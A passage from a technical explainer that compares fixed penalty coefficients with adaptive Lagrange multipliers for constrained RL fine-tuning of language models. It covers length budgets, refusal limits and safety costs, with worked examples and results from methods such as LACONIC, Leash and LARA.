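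However, these results are weaker evidence against a fixed coefficient than they appear. Training accuracy was almost the same in every run, so by that measure a trainer who only needed to stay under 50% could have stopped after the second run. A better search would also have been faster. Interpolating linearly between runs 2 and 4, with the coefficient on a logarithmic scale, gives a coefficient of 0.229, which would probably have hit the target on the fifth run.

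Ramirez and colleagues' other experiment compares how precisely a trainer has to choose a penalty coefficient with how precisely they have to choose a multiplier's step size, which determines how fast the multiplier changes. They trained a simple classifier on 400 points and required it to give one of two classes an average probability of at least 70%. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, for the coefficient and the step size. None of the coefficients gave 70%. A coefficient of 1 gave 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with an accuracy of 74%. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes gave 70%, with an accuracy of 84%. The five smallest step sizes failed because they changed the multiplier too slowly or, in the case of zero, not at all.

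Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer grid might well include a coefficient between 1 and 2.15 that works. The multiplier settled in that range, at 1.83, so a few more runs might have been enough to find one. There is also no particular reason to test a coefficient and a step size on the same grid, since they are different quantities. Still, the experiment shows that the coefficient has to be nearly right, while the step size can be off by a factor of a thousand.

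Sweeps of this kind are common. Safe RLHF compares training with seven fixed coefficients to training with its multiplier. When there are several side properties, the trainer has to search for their coefficients jointly. In the running example, raising the coefficient on length could lead the model to refuse more often, and the trainer would then have to adjust the coefficient on refusals too.

### When no coefficient works

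In some problems, no amount of searching for a coefficient would help. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimizing $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, subject to $\sin x \le \varepsilon$. The cosine falls as $x$ increases, so if $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the best choice is the largest allowed value, $x = \pi/6$, where the cosine is 0.866.

A fixed penalty replaces this with minimizing

$$P(x) = \cos x + c \sin x.$$

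The second derivative, $-\cos x - c\sin x$, is negative throughout the range. The graph of $P$ is therefore shaped like a hill, and its lowest point is at one of the ends. Since $P(0) = 1$ and $P(\pi/2) = c$, there are only three outcomes:

- If $c < 1$, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, where the sine is 1, twice the limit.
- If $c > 1$, the minimum is at 0, where the sine is 0 and the cosine has its worst value.
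- If $c = 1$, the two ends tie.

Minimizing $P$ does not lead to $\pi/6$ for any coefficient. Even the correct shadow price, $\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2} \approx 0.577$, fails. It makes the derivative of $P$ zero at $\pi/6$, but that point is a maximum, where $P$ is 1.155, compared with 1 and 0.577 at the ends.

The cause is the one Weitzman identified for producers. The marginal cost of holding the sine back falls as restraint increases, so once a little restraint is worthwhile, full restraint is too. In general, a fixed penalty can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve, so it skips any stretch where the curve is concave.

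A language model could face a similar choice if it got 60% of problems right by answering at once in 200 tokens, 85% by reasoning for 3,000 tokens, and only 65% by breaking off halfway, at 1,600. Full reasoning would add 25 percentage points for 2,800 more tokens, or 0.89 points per hundred tokens. The model would do best to reason in full whenever the coefficient was below 0.89 and to answer at once whenever it was higher, so no coefficient would make breaking off halfway the best choice.

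But a language model samples its responses, so it can mix the two strategies, which isn't possible in the cosine example. If it reasons on half of its attempts, it averages 1,600 tokens and gets 72.5% right, which is much better than breaking off. A limit of 1,600 tokens on the mean length would select exactly this mixture. A fixed penalty with a coefficient of 0.89 allows this mixture but gives every other mixture the same score, so the coefficient does not determine the mean length.

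A KL penalty breaks the tie. If the reference model is equally likely to use either strategy, the best odds of reasoning are

$$\frac{P(\text{reason})}{P(\text{answer at once})} = \exp\!\left(\frac{0.25 - 2800\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\lambda$ is the coefficient in units of reward per token and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.001$, raising $\lambda$ by less than 2% is enough to reduce the share of attempts with reasoning from 90% to 10%. A suitable coefficient exists, but the trainer would have to find it almost exactly.

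In real training sets, problems differ in how much reasoning helps, so the model would switch strategies at a different coefficient for each one, and the mean length would change more gradually. The counterexample therefore seems more a warning about sudden jumps than a reason to expect fixed penalties to fail. If a slightly higher coefficient makes the length collapse, the trainer has probably reached such a jump and should stop searching for a value in between.

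### Where a fixed penalty is enough

The case for fixed penalties is partly convenience. A single objective stays the same throughout training, and standard optimizers and schedules work without changes. Ramirez and colleagues accept that moderate tuning often gives an acceptable trade-off, but add that this is not the same as meeting a requirement.

Most of the objections to a fixed coefficient don't apply when the secondary objective is a preference rather than a specific target. A trainer who knows that a hundred tokens are worth 0.8 points can use that as the coefficient and accept whatever length results, without searching for a value. The digit experiment took seven runs because it had to hit 50%, but a trainer with no particular percentage in mind would have needed only one or two.

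Their critique also doesn't apply to the rectified penalties introduced earlier, which penalize only violations. They regard these as a sound way to solve constrained problems.

### Charging only for the excess

A rectified penalty changes the objective in the mathematics example to

$$A(L) - \lambda \max(0,\, L - d).$$

Suppose the limit $d$ is 2,000 tokens. Below it, there is no penalty, so training lengthens the responses as long as accuracy improves. Above it, the penalty rises with each token at a rate of $\lambda$. At 2,000 tokens, accuracy rises by 0.81 points per hundred extra tokens, so any coefficient above 0.81 stops the responses from growing past the limit. A coefficient of 2 would still do so if the slope were twice what the trainer expected. A coefficient of 0.5 is too low, and the responses would settle at about 2,485 tokens, just as they would with an ordinary penalty of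 the same size.

The trainer therefore only has to find a coefficient that is large enough, which is much easier than finding the right one. This works even in the cosine example. If the penalty applies only to the part of $\sin x$ above 0.5, the score is 0.866 at $\pi/6$ and $0.5c$ at $\pi/2$, so any $c$ above 1.73 gives the correct answer. This threshold is three times the shadow price because the penalty has to outweigh the whole gain from jumping to the far end, as well as the gain from the first small step over the limit.

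*Certifiable Safe RLHF* uses a rectified penalty for harmful responses, in place of the multiplier in Safe RLHF. Its main theorem says how large the coefficient has to be. If the reward is at most $R_{\max}$ and the trainer can tolerate an average cost of $d + \epsilon$, then

$$\lambda \ge \frac{R_{\max}}{\epsilon}$$

is enough, and the resulting model earns at least as much reward as the best model within the limit.

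In the proof, the best model within the limit incurs no penalty, so its score is at least zero. A model that exceeds the limit by more than $\epsilon$ incurs a penalty of more than $\lambda\epsilon \ge R_{\max}$, so its score is below zero and it cannot be optimal. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative. If they can be as low as $-R_{\max}$, the same argument requires a coefficient twice as large. The theorem describes the best possible model under the penalty, which training may not find, and it bounds only the average cost.

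The required coefficient can be very large, such as 1,000 for rewards of up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.01. The experiments used a moderate value chosen by trial, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply to the resulting models. When the coefficient varied between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) were still unsafe. A fixed coefficient of 30 brought every response into the safe region but considerably lowered helpfulness scores.

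A rectified penalty reduces helpfulness even when the model is within the limit, though in theory it should not. Sampling noise is one likely reason. The penalty applies whenever a batch of responses exceeds the limit, and many batches do so by chance if the model's true average is close to the limit. If the shadow price is 1 and the coefficient is 30, the reward and the penalty balance when roughly one batch in 30 exceeds the limit. With a 2% limit on refusals and batches of 500 requests, the true refusal rate would then be only a little over 1%. A larger coefficient or a smaller batch would push it lower. Choosing a "large enough" coefficient is therefore safe advice for meeting the limit, but a coefficient far above the shadow price reduces helpfulness.

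People compared the new method's responses to 1,172 prompts with Safe RLHF's. The new method won 54% of the comparisons on helpfulness and 59% on harmlessness, counting ties as half. The two methods also used different cost models, so a further experiment separates the effects by having people label responses from all four combinations of method and cost model.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
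|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| New | Multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| New | Rectified | 93.6% | 90.3% |

Switching from the multiplier to the rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6 percentage points with the old cost model and 18 with the new one. Replacing the old cost model with the new one had a larger effect, adding 11 points with the multiplier and 23 with the rectified penalty. In a separate test, the old cost model had classed 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. A penalty based on such scores discourages a lot of harmless text, which may be why the rectified penalty helped less with the old cost model.

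The result is encouraging for rectified penalties, but it comes from a single set of prompts that the researchers assembled themselves and that resembles the data they used to train the new cost model. They also list the choice of coefficient as a limitation, because it depends on the task. Rectified penalties therefore still require a search for the coefficient, though a shorter one.

### Delaying the penalty

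The slope of the accuracy curve changes as the model learns. Early in training, a model may not yet be able to use long reasoning effectively, so shortening it barely reduces accuracy, and even a small penalty makes responses very short. The model then rarely produces the long responses it could have learned from. This suggests training without the penalty at first.

*Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) describes such a schedule. The first stage rewarded only accuracy and format, and the second added a length penalty with a coefficient of 0.1. Training with the penalty produced shorter responses than further training without it, at similar accuracy. The comparison did not include a penalty from the start, so it does not show whether the delay helped.

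Other schedules react to the model's progress. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that Light-R1 limits the reward for shortening correct answers to prevent an early "length collapse", and that a method by Su and Cardie adjusts the coefficient based on the model's current accuracy. Su and Cardie's method resembles a multiplier, but it responds to the main objective and does not enforce a length limit.

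Liu, Cao and colleagues go further and reward length early in training. Their method, Bingo, fits a line to recent training accuracy. While accuracy is rising, wrong answers get a higher reward if they contain more of the tokens that a scoring function rates as important. Once accuracy levels off, Bingo starts penalizing those tokens, by an amount that grows with each step. The full version also penalizes unimportant tokens throughout. This full version solved 82.2% of MATH500, using 894 tokens on average.

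The schedule by itself had mixed results. Compared with training without a length reward, it shortened responses on MATH500 by a fifth, to 2,204 tokens, but accuracy fell from 81.4% to 79.0%. On AIME 2024, responses fell from 6,961 tokens to 5,047 and accuracy rose from 26.7% to 30.0%, a difference of one problem in 30. Penalizing only the unimportant tokens, without the schedule, shortened MATH500 responses further, to 1,734 tokens, with no loss of accuracy. Most of Bingo's advantage on MATH500 seems to come from which tokens it penalizes, and less from the schedule.

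### Training first and adjusting afterwards

It may be better still to leave some trade-offs out of training altogether. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, studied classifiers for which one kind of error is much worse than another. Their main example is detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where missing a case might be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach is to give pneumonia 99 times the weight in training. They compared it with training without weights and then adjusting the predicted probabilities with a formula. For two possible diagnoses, a probability $q$ of pneumonia becomes

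$$\frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}.$$

They judged both approaches by the weighted loss, which weighted training had been trained on. Adjusting afterwards still had a lower average loss over five runs, 0.749 compared with 0.805, and its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. It also had a lower average loss in the six other comparisons, by 27% for recognizing cats in a standard set of images but by only 1% for one of the lung conditions. The final classifications improved less, and in two cases not at all.

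Autor and colleagues explain this by noting that a loss function determines both which answer the model gives and how much the model gains from learning to tell cases apart. The weights are right for choosing an answer but can weaken the incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best prediction is 92% for a patient with a 10% chance of pneumonia and 99% for one with a 50% chance. These predictions are so close that learning to distinguish the patients hardly reduces the loss. Training without weights preserves the incentive to learn, and the formula then makes the predictions more cautious. Without this adjustment, the unweighted model did much worse than the weighted one.

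The finding comes from image classifiers trained on labeled examples, so it is only suggestive for penalties in reinforcement learning. It also applies only when there is something the trainer can adjust after training. A model's typical response length has no simple setting like this, but refusal may. A trainer could teach a model to estimate the probability that a request is harmful, then choose the probability above which it refuses. Raising that cutoff leads to fewer refusals of harmless requests but more answers to harmful ones, and changing it doesn't require another training run. If the estimates are good enough, some cutoff will meet both the 2% and the 95% limits.

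## Running an adaptive Lagrange multiplier

Tuning a fixed penalty can take several training runs, because the trainer changes the coefficient only after seeing a run's final results. With a Lagrange multiplier, the search for the coefficient happens within a single run.

### The training loop

Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample a batch of prompts and let the model write several responses to each.
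2. Score every response for reward $r$ and cost $c$.
3. Update the model to favor responses with a high $r - \lambda c$, keeping $\lambda$ fixed.
4. Compare the batch's mean cost $\bar c$ with the limit $d$, and update the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\bar c - d)\big).$$

The step size $\eta$ determines how fast the multiplier moves. The multiplier never goes below zero, because a negative value would reward the model for having more of the side property. Trainers usually start it at zero, and training is ordinary reinforcement learning until it rises. Any other starting value is a guess at how much reward a given reduction in the side property is worth. Ramirez and colleagues say this guess is as arbitrary as a penalty coefficient, but later updates can correct it.

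Step 4 takes almost no computation. In two small experiments by Ramirez and colleagues, runs with a multiplier took about 5% and 2% longer than runs with a fixed penalty. When the side property is length, a multiplier can save time. Training steps with LACONIC were 19% faster than with plain GRPO and used 22% less GPU memory, because the responses were shorter.

When there are several limits, each has its own multiplier. It helps to divide each violation by its limit, so that step 4 uses $\bar c/d - 1$. In the running example, the violation is then 0.1 both for a mean of 440 tokens against a limit of 400 and for a refusal rate of 2.2% against a limit of 2%, so the trainer can start with the same step size for both multipliers.

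Ziegler and colleagues used an early relative of this method, an adaptive KL coefficient, to fine-tune language models from human preferences in 2019. They adjusted the coefficient to keep the KL divergence near a target, correcting it when it was too low as well as too high, whereas a multiplier for an upper limit drops to zero once the model is well below the limit.

### LACONIC with a budget of 2,000 tokens

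LACONIC, the method for shortening the output of reasoning models, follows this loop with two changes. Let $L$ be the length of a response, $\bar L$ the mean length in the batch and $B$ the token budget. The model update uses the score

$$r - \lambda \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{L - B}{B}\right),$$

and the multiplier update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\lambda + \eta\left(\frac{\bar L}{B} - 1\right),\; 0,\; \Lambda\right).$$

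The first change is that the score penalizes only tokens above the budget. The second is the ceiling $\Lambda$ on the multiplier.

The table shows how the multiplier changes over a hypothetical run with a budget of 2,000 tokens. The step size is 0.002, which Liu and colleagues apparently used for that budget.

| Training steps | Mean length | Change in $\lambda$ per step | $\lambda$ at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
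| 1–100 | 3,000 | +0.0010 | 0.10 |
| 101–150 | 2,400 | +0.0004 | 0.12 |
| 151–200 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 201–250 | 1,800 | −0.0002 | 0.11 |

At $\lambda = 0.12$, a response's score drops by 0.12 for every 2,000 tokens over the budget. If a correct answer earns 1, that is equivalent to 0.6 percentage points of accuracy per hundred tokens, close to the 0.8 points in the worked example for a fixed penalty.

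Suppose the model writes four responses to a problem at this point. A correct one of 1,900 tokens scores 1, a correct one of 3,000 tokens scores 0.94, a wrong one of 1,000 tokens scores 0, and a wrong one of 4,000 tokens scores −0.12. GRPO turns these scores into advantages of 1.05, 0.94, −0.88 and −1.11, which depend far more on correctness than on length.

### Why a linear cost made responses collapse

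The textbook Lagrangian would use the linear cost $(L-B)/B$ in the model update, without clipping it at zero. A response below the budget then has a negative cost, so it gets a bonus. At $\lambda = 0.12$, a ten-token response gets almost 0.12 for being short, even if it is wrong.

That bonus is too small to outweigh the reward for a correct answer. But when all the responses to a prompt are wrong, the bonus is the only difference between their rewards, and GRPO scales it up, giving the shortest response a large advantage. Once the model has collapsed, the multiplier falls slowly because the violation cannot be lower than −1. With a step size of 0.002, the multiplier takes about 60 steps to fall from 0.12 to zero, and it rewards shortness throughout.

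Liu and colleagues saw this collapse in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small mathematics model that they trained with a budget of 550 tokens. Accuracy during training fell from 40% to 8%, and the average response shrank to fewer than ten tokens. The model later recovered, and its final test results were almost the same as with the clipped cost. The other model they tested, DeepScaleR-1.5B, did worse with the linear cost than with the clipped cost. With a budget of 1,500 tokens, it reached 47.4% accuracy and averaged 3,281 tokens with the linear cost, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens with the clipped cost.

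The clipped cost also has a drawback. A true limit on the mean penalizes every token equally, but the clipped cost penalizes only the tokens after the first 2,000 in each response. Responses to easy problems can therefore use more tokens than they need without penalty, while longer responses to hard problems are penalized.

Liu and colleagues bound the resulting loss. If the multiplier settles at $\lambda$, the expected reward is at most $\lambda C$ below the best possible under the limit, where $C$ is the average clipped cost of the model that achieves that best reward. If $\lambda$ is 0.1 and $C$ is 0.2, using the clipped cost lowers accuracy by at most two percentage points. They also give a bound that can be computed without knowing $\lambda$ or $C$. It is $B/L_{\max}$, where $B$ is the budget and $L_{\max}$ is the longest response the training setup allows. With a budget of 2,000 and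 a maximum of 4,000, this bound is 50 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful.

### The ceiling on the multiplier

If the multiplier rises too far, a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. A correct response of the maximum length scores

$$1 - \lambda\,\frac{L_{\max} - B}{B},$$

and a wrong response within the budget scores 0. To keep the correct one ahead, the multiplier has to stay below

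$$\Lambda = \frac{B}{L_{\max} - B}.$$

With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the ceiling on $\lambda$ is 1. At $\lambda = 1.5$, a correct 4,000-token response would score −0.5, and a short wrong answer would score higher. Tighter budgets need lower ceilings. For a budget of 1,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1/3.

When Liu and colleagues tested different step sizes with a budget of 1,500, they set the ceiling at 0.3 or lower, although the formula allows 0.6. The formula also assumes that correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. A helpfulness score has no natural zero, so a trainer who uses such a score has to decide how much helpfulness a violation may outweigh.

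### How LACONIC compares with other methods

Liu and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They gave DeepScaleR-1.5B a budget of 2,000 tokens and trained it for 300 steps. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B a budget of 1,500 tokens and trained it for 500 steps. They cut off responses at 4,000 tokens during training but allowed 32,000 in the tests.

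The experiments compared LACONIC with plain GRPO and three other ways of controlling length. L1 puts a target length in the prompt and penalizes deviations from it. Its L1-Exact version trains the model to match the target, while L1-Max trains it only to stay below the target. ThinkPrune sets a hard cap on length and tightens it in stages. The third method is Arora and Zanette's reward with a fixed coefficient. The table gives average accuracy and length on four sets of mathematics problems.

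| Method | DeepScaleR: accuracy | Tokens | DeepSeek: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% | 5,176 | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| L1-Exact | 44.6% | 3,904 | – | – |
| L1-Max | 45.4% | 2,231 | – | – |
| Arora and Zanette | 47.2% | 3,277 | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| ThinkPrune | 49.7% | 2,819 | 43.9% | 3,015 |
| LACONIC | 50.3% | 2,462 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

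LACONIC was the most accurate of the trained models in both cases, but it led ThinkPrune by less than a point. On the DeepSeek model, its accuracy was 2.1 points lower than with no further training.

Accuracy on some benchmarks also changed by more than the small average loss on DeepScaleR. It fell by 4.0 points on AIME 2024, the hardest set, and by 3.0 on OlympiadBench, but rose by 4.1 on the Minerva problems. For a trainer who cares most about the hardest problems, this result is worse than the average suggests. On Qwen3-8B, a larger model with a budget of 1,000 tokens, LACONIC nearly halved response length compared with GRPO but lost 2.8 points of accuracy, though it still did slightly better than both versions of L1.

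Changing the budget required no changes to other settings. Budgets of 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 tokens gave accuracies of 50.3%, 48.3% and 47.1% on DeepScaleR, and average test lengths of 2,462, 2,119 and 1,643 tokens, all over budget. With a budget of 1,500, step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 made little difference to accuracy, which stayed between 47.6% and 48.3%.

A further experiment replaced the adaptive multiplier with three constant values, for a budget of 1,000 tokens.

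| Multiplier | Accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001, constant | 46.8% | 3,396 |
| 0.01, constant | 45.6% | 2,897 |
| 0.05, constant | 41.5% | 1,528 |
| Adaptive | 47.1% | 1,643 |

The adaptive run was 5.5 points more accurate than the run with a constant multiplier of 0.05, and its responses were only slightly longer. Theory does not fully explain this large difference. Once an adaptive multiplier has settled, the model maximizes the same score as it would with a constant of that value. The advantage must therefore come from earlier in training, such as from starting without a penalty and tightening gradually.

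GRPO can make a tiny length penalty as powerful as a large one when all the responses to a prompt are correct. This effect cannot have dominated here, because the smallest constant, 0.001, left responses about as long as plain GRPO did. The run with that constant was also 1.6 points less accurate than plain GRPO for no obvious reason, which suggests that differences of a point or two between single runs are not very meaningful.

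### Leash and the value of adapting

*LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested an adaptive multiplier against a constant one more directly. Its method, Leash, also penalizes only the tokens above a target length, but it gives correct answers +1 and wrong ones −1, and keeps the total score between −1 and 1. A wrong answer already has the lowest possible score, so only correct answers lose anything for being long, and they can never score below a wrong one, however high the multiplier is. This solves the problem that LACONIC's ceiling addresses, except that a very long correct answer can score the same as a wrong one. With a multiplier of 1 and a target of 4,000 tokens, that happens at 12,000 tokens.

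The constant version fixed the multiplier at the adaptive version's starting value, which was 0.1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. The table gives average results on four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model and target | Untrained | Constant | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, 4,000 tokens | 33.1%, 15,727 tokens | 31.5%, 6,635 tokens | 33.9%, 5,873 tokens |
| Qwen3 4B, 12,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 73.5%, 15,953 tokens | 74.6%, 14,428 tokens |
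| Qwen3 4B, 8,000 tokens | 75.5%, 19,553 tokens | 69.9%, 12,072 tokens | 70.1%, 12,042 tokens |

Adapting the multiplier gave shorter responses and higher accuracy in the first two rows, and made almost no difference in the third. On two tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the constant version with the 12,000-token target was more accurate, at 71.2% against 70.4% for the adaptive version. The experiment shows that an adaptive multiplier can improve on an untuned constant, but trying a few constants might have worked as well.

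In the run with the 4,000-token target, the multiplier rose until about step 150 and then fell, nearly reaching zero by step 450. Mean length dropped from about 9,000 tokens to below 3,000 and settled near 2,000, half the target. Responses did not grow longer again when the penalty disappeared, so the model had probably learned to do without the extra tokens. Fixing the multiplier at its final value from the start would have amounted to ordinary training without a length penalty, and the responses would probably have stayed longer.

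### Reading the logs

An adaptive multiplier can fail in several ways, and plotting it alongside the mean cost usually shows which one has occurred.

| What the log shows | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and multiplier rise and fall in waves, with the multiplier peaking later | Oscillation | A smaller step size, or damping |
| Cost is still falling toward the limit when training ends, and the multiplier is still rising | A slow multiplier | A larger step size or a higher starting value |
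| The multiplier jitters although the cost has no trend | Small batches | Larger batches, or an average over several |
| The multiplier keeps rising although the cost has stopped falling | A limit that the model cannot meet | A looser limit or different training data |

The largest usable step size depends on how strongly the model responds to the multiplier. Suppose that raising the multiplier by 0.01 immediately lowers mean length by 10% of the budget. Near the solution, each update then multiplies the error in $\lambda$ by $1 - 10\eta$. With $\eta = 0.002$ the factor is 0.98 and the error halves every 34 steps, while with $\eta = 0.01$ it halves about every seven. With $\eta = 0.15$ the factor is −0.5, so the multiplier overshoots each time but still settles. With $\eta = 0.2$ it oscillates without settling. Real models take many updates to respond, so oscillation starts at much smaller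 step sizes. A flat marginal cost curve also makes oscillation worse.

The multiplier grows more slowly when the violation is smaller. With a step size of 0.002, it takes 100 steps to reach 0.1 if the mean is 50% over the limit, but 1,000 steps if the mean is only 5% over. The last part of a violation can therefore take the longest to remove.

Small batches are a bigger problem for rates than for lengths. If response lengths have a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens, the mean of 500 responses is typically off by 45 tokens, about 2% of a 2,000-token budget. If the refusal rate is at its limit of 2%, a measurement on 500 harmless requests is typically off by 0.6 percentage points, or 31% of the limit. Relative to the limit, that error is about 14 times as large as the error for length. The problem is worse for toxicity because, at a rate of 0.1%, about 60% of batches of 500 replies contain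 no toxic replies, and the multiplier falls after each of those batches.

Noise also keeps the multiplier's average above zero when the model already meets the limit, because random errors can raise the multiplier from zero but cannot push it below. The penalty then restricts the model more than the limit requires. Averaging the cost over the last ten or twenty batches before each update reduces this effect, but makes the multiplier slower to respond to real changes.

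A multiplier that never stops growing often means that the model cannot satisfy the constraint, and Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a useful diagnostic. If the multiplier has a ceiling, it will stay stuck at its maximum instead. A trainer can check with a short run that trains only to reduce the cost. If the cost still does not fall below the limit, no multiplier will make the model satisfy the constraint.

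### Averages and final models

Oscillation is more than a tuning problem, because many mathematical guarantees for multiplier methods apply only to an average over the whole run. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain the difficulty with a simple game between two players. In its smallest version, $x$ stands for the model and $y$ for the multiplier, and the updates are

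$$x_{t+1} = x_t + a\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - a\,x_t.$$

The solution is $x = y = 0$, but each step multiplies the distance from it by $\sqrt{1 + a^2}$, so the point spirals outward. With $a = 0.1$, the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it. With suitably small steps, the average of all the points can still approach the solution, because points on opposite sides of it cancel.

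This average is of little use to someone who has to release a model. If the refusal rate alternates between 0% and 4%, the average meets a 2% limit, but stopping the run at the wrong moment leaves a model that refuses 4% of harmless requests. Averaging the parameters of all the models does not reliably solve this, because the resulting network may not match their average behavior. Answering each request with a randomly chosen saved model would reproduce the average, but users would find the assistant inconsistent.

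A KL penalty helps stabilize the model's side of the problem, but it may not be enough. Li, Ju and Shroff show this with a model that has only two possible answers. The better-rated answer violates a safety rule, so the model is allowed to choose it at most 30% of the time. With a weak KL penalty and large steps, the ordinary updates kept oscillating.

### Damping the multiplier

An ordinary multiplier depends on the sum of all past violations, so it keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is falling fast. It is therefore highest just as the cost reaches the limit, which makes the model overshoot.

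Proportional-integral control, or PI control, adds a term for the current violation. Let $v_t$ be the violation at step $t$. The weight on the cost becomes

$$w_t = \max\!\left(0,\; \eta \sum_{s \le t} v_s + \kappa\, v_t\right),$$

where $\kappa$ is the damping coefficient. Suppose the budget is 2,000 tokens and $\kappa$ is 0.05. When the mean is 2,400 tokens, the second term adds 0.01 to the weight. When the mean has dropped to 1,800, the same term subtracts 0.005. The weight therefore starts to fall while the length is still coming down, and this reduces the overshoot.

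Optimistic updates do almost the same thing. They replace the latest violation in the multiplier's update with a forecast, $2v_t - v_{t-1}$, which assumes that the next change will equal the last one. The update can be rewritten as

$$\eta\,(2v_t - v_{t-1}) = \eta\, v_t + \eta\,(v_t - v_{t-1}).$$

As long as the weight stays above zero, this is the step-by-step form of PI control with $\kappa = \eta$.

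The augmented Lagrangian produces the same correction as PI control. It subtracts a penalty of $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}v^2$ from the objective as well as the usual term $\lambda v$. The derivative of their sum with respect to $v$ is $\lambda + \kappa v$, so the model's update weights the cost by the multiplier plus $\kappa$ times the current violation. Ramirez and colleagues treat the two methods as equivalent.

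The squared term also explains why damping can solve problems that a fixed penalty cannot. In the example of minimizing $\cos x$ subject to $\sin x \le 0.5$, the correct answer, $x = \pi/6$, was a local maximum of the penalized objective. An ordinary multiplier does not settle there either, because the objective curves downward at that point for every value of the multiplier. At the solution, its second derivative is −1.155. The squared term adds $\kappa\cos^2(\pi/6) = 0.75\kappa$, so any $\kappa$ above 1.54 makes the point a local minimum. With PI updates and enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues found the correct answer for all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

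Damping adds another coefficient to tune and passes the noise of each batch into the weight. Ramirez and colleagues suggest starting with the plain method and adding damping only if it oscillates or fails to converge. For a limit on length, where the signal is fairly clean, this order has little downside. For a rare property such as toxicity, the trainer should smooth the measurements before adding damping, because damping reacts to each one.

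### Guarantees for the last step

Li, Ju and Shroff prove that with optimistic updates the final model converges to the solution, not just the average of the models over training. The error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that at least one model meets every limit with some margin, and it treats the model as a list of probabilities that training can set freely. For a neural network, they prove only that the final model ends up within a distance of the solution that depends on how accurate the updates are.

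In their experiment, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the safety constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. This shows that it tolerates badly chosen step sizes better, but not whether it is better when both methods use well-chosen ones. The implementation was also simpler than the algorithm in the proof, because only the multiplier's update used the forecast.

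LACONIC also has a guarantee about the last step, where the multiplier converges if the step size is small enough, a higher multiplier never leads to longer responses, and the ceiling is high enough to enforce the budget. But the proof assumes that the model reaches its best possible score for the current multiplier before the multiplier changes again, while in a real run the model takes only one step at a time. The assumption removes the circling, which happens because the model and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other.

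### Solving for the multiplier before training

With a KL penalty, a trainer can estimate the right multiplier without training the model at all. For any fixed $\lambda$, theory gives the model that maximizes the penalized score:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto e^{(r - \lambda c)/\beta}\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the KL penalty. Substituting this into the constrained problem leaves a function of $\lambda$ alone:

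$$g(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} \exp\!\left(\frac{r - \lambda c}{\beta}\right) + \lambda d.$$

The best multiplier minimizes $g$, whose derivative is the limit minus the mean cost, $d - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c]$. The mean cost never rises as $\lambda$ grows, so the trainer can find the point where it equals the limit by repeatedly halving an interval. This requires only responses from the reference model and their scores. Each response gets a weight proportional to $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$, and the weighted average of the costs estimates the mean cost the trained model would have.

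For example, suppose the reference model gives two responses to a prompt equally often. One has reward 2 and cost 1, the other has reward 1 and cost 0, and $\beta$ is 1. The limit on mean cost is 0.2. Without a multiplier, the best model would choose the costly response 73% of the time. A multiplier of 4 reduces this to 5%, which is lower than the limit requires. A multiplier of 2 gives 27%, 3 gives 12% and 2.5 gives 18%. Halving the interval a few more times gives a multiplier of 2.39, which meets the limit.

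*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* applies this calculation in a method called LARA, using 2,000 prompts with 20 responses each. To be cautious, LARA repeats the search on 10,000 random resamples of the data and picks a multiplier near the top of the resulting range. The whole process takes about two minutes. LARA does not change the model itself. For each new prompt, the model writes 20 responses, and the system returns the one with the highest $r - \lambda c$. The table shows how the multiplier for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model changes as the limit on mean cost gets tighter.

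| Limit on mean cost | Multiplier | Mean cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | – |

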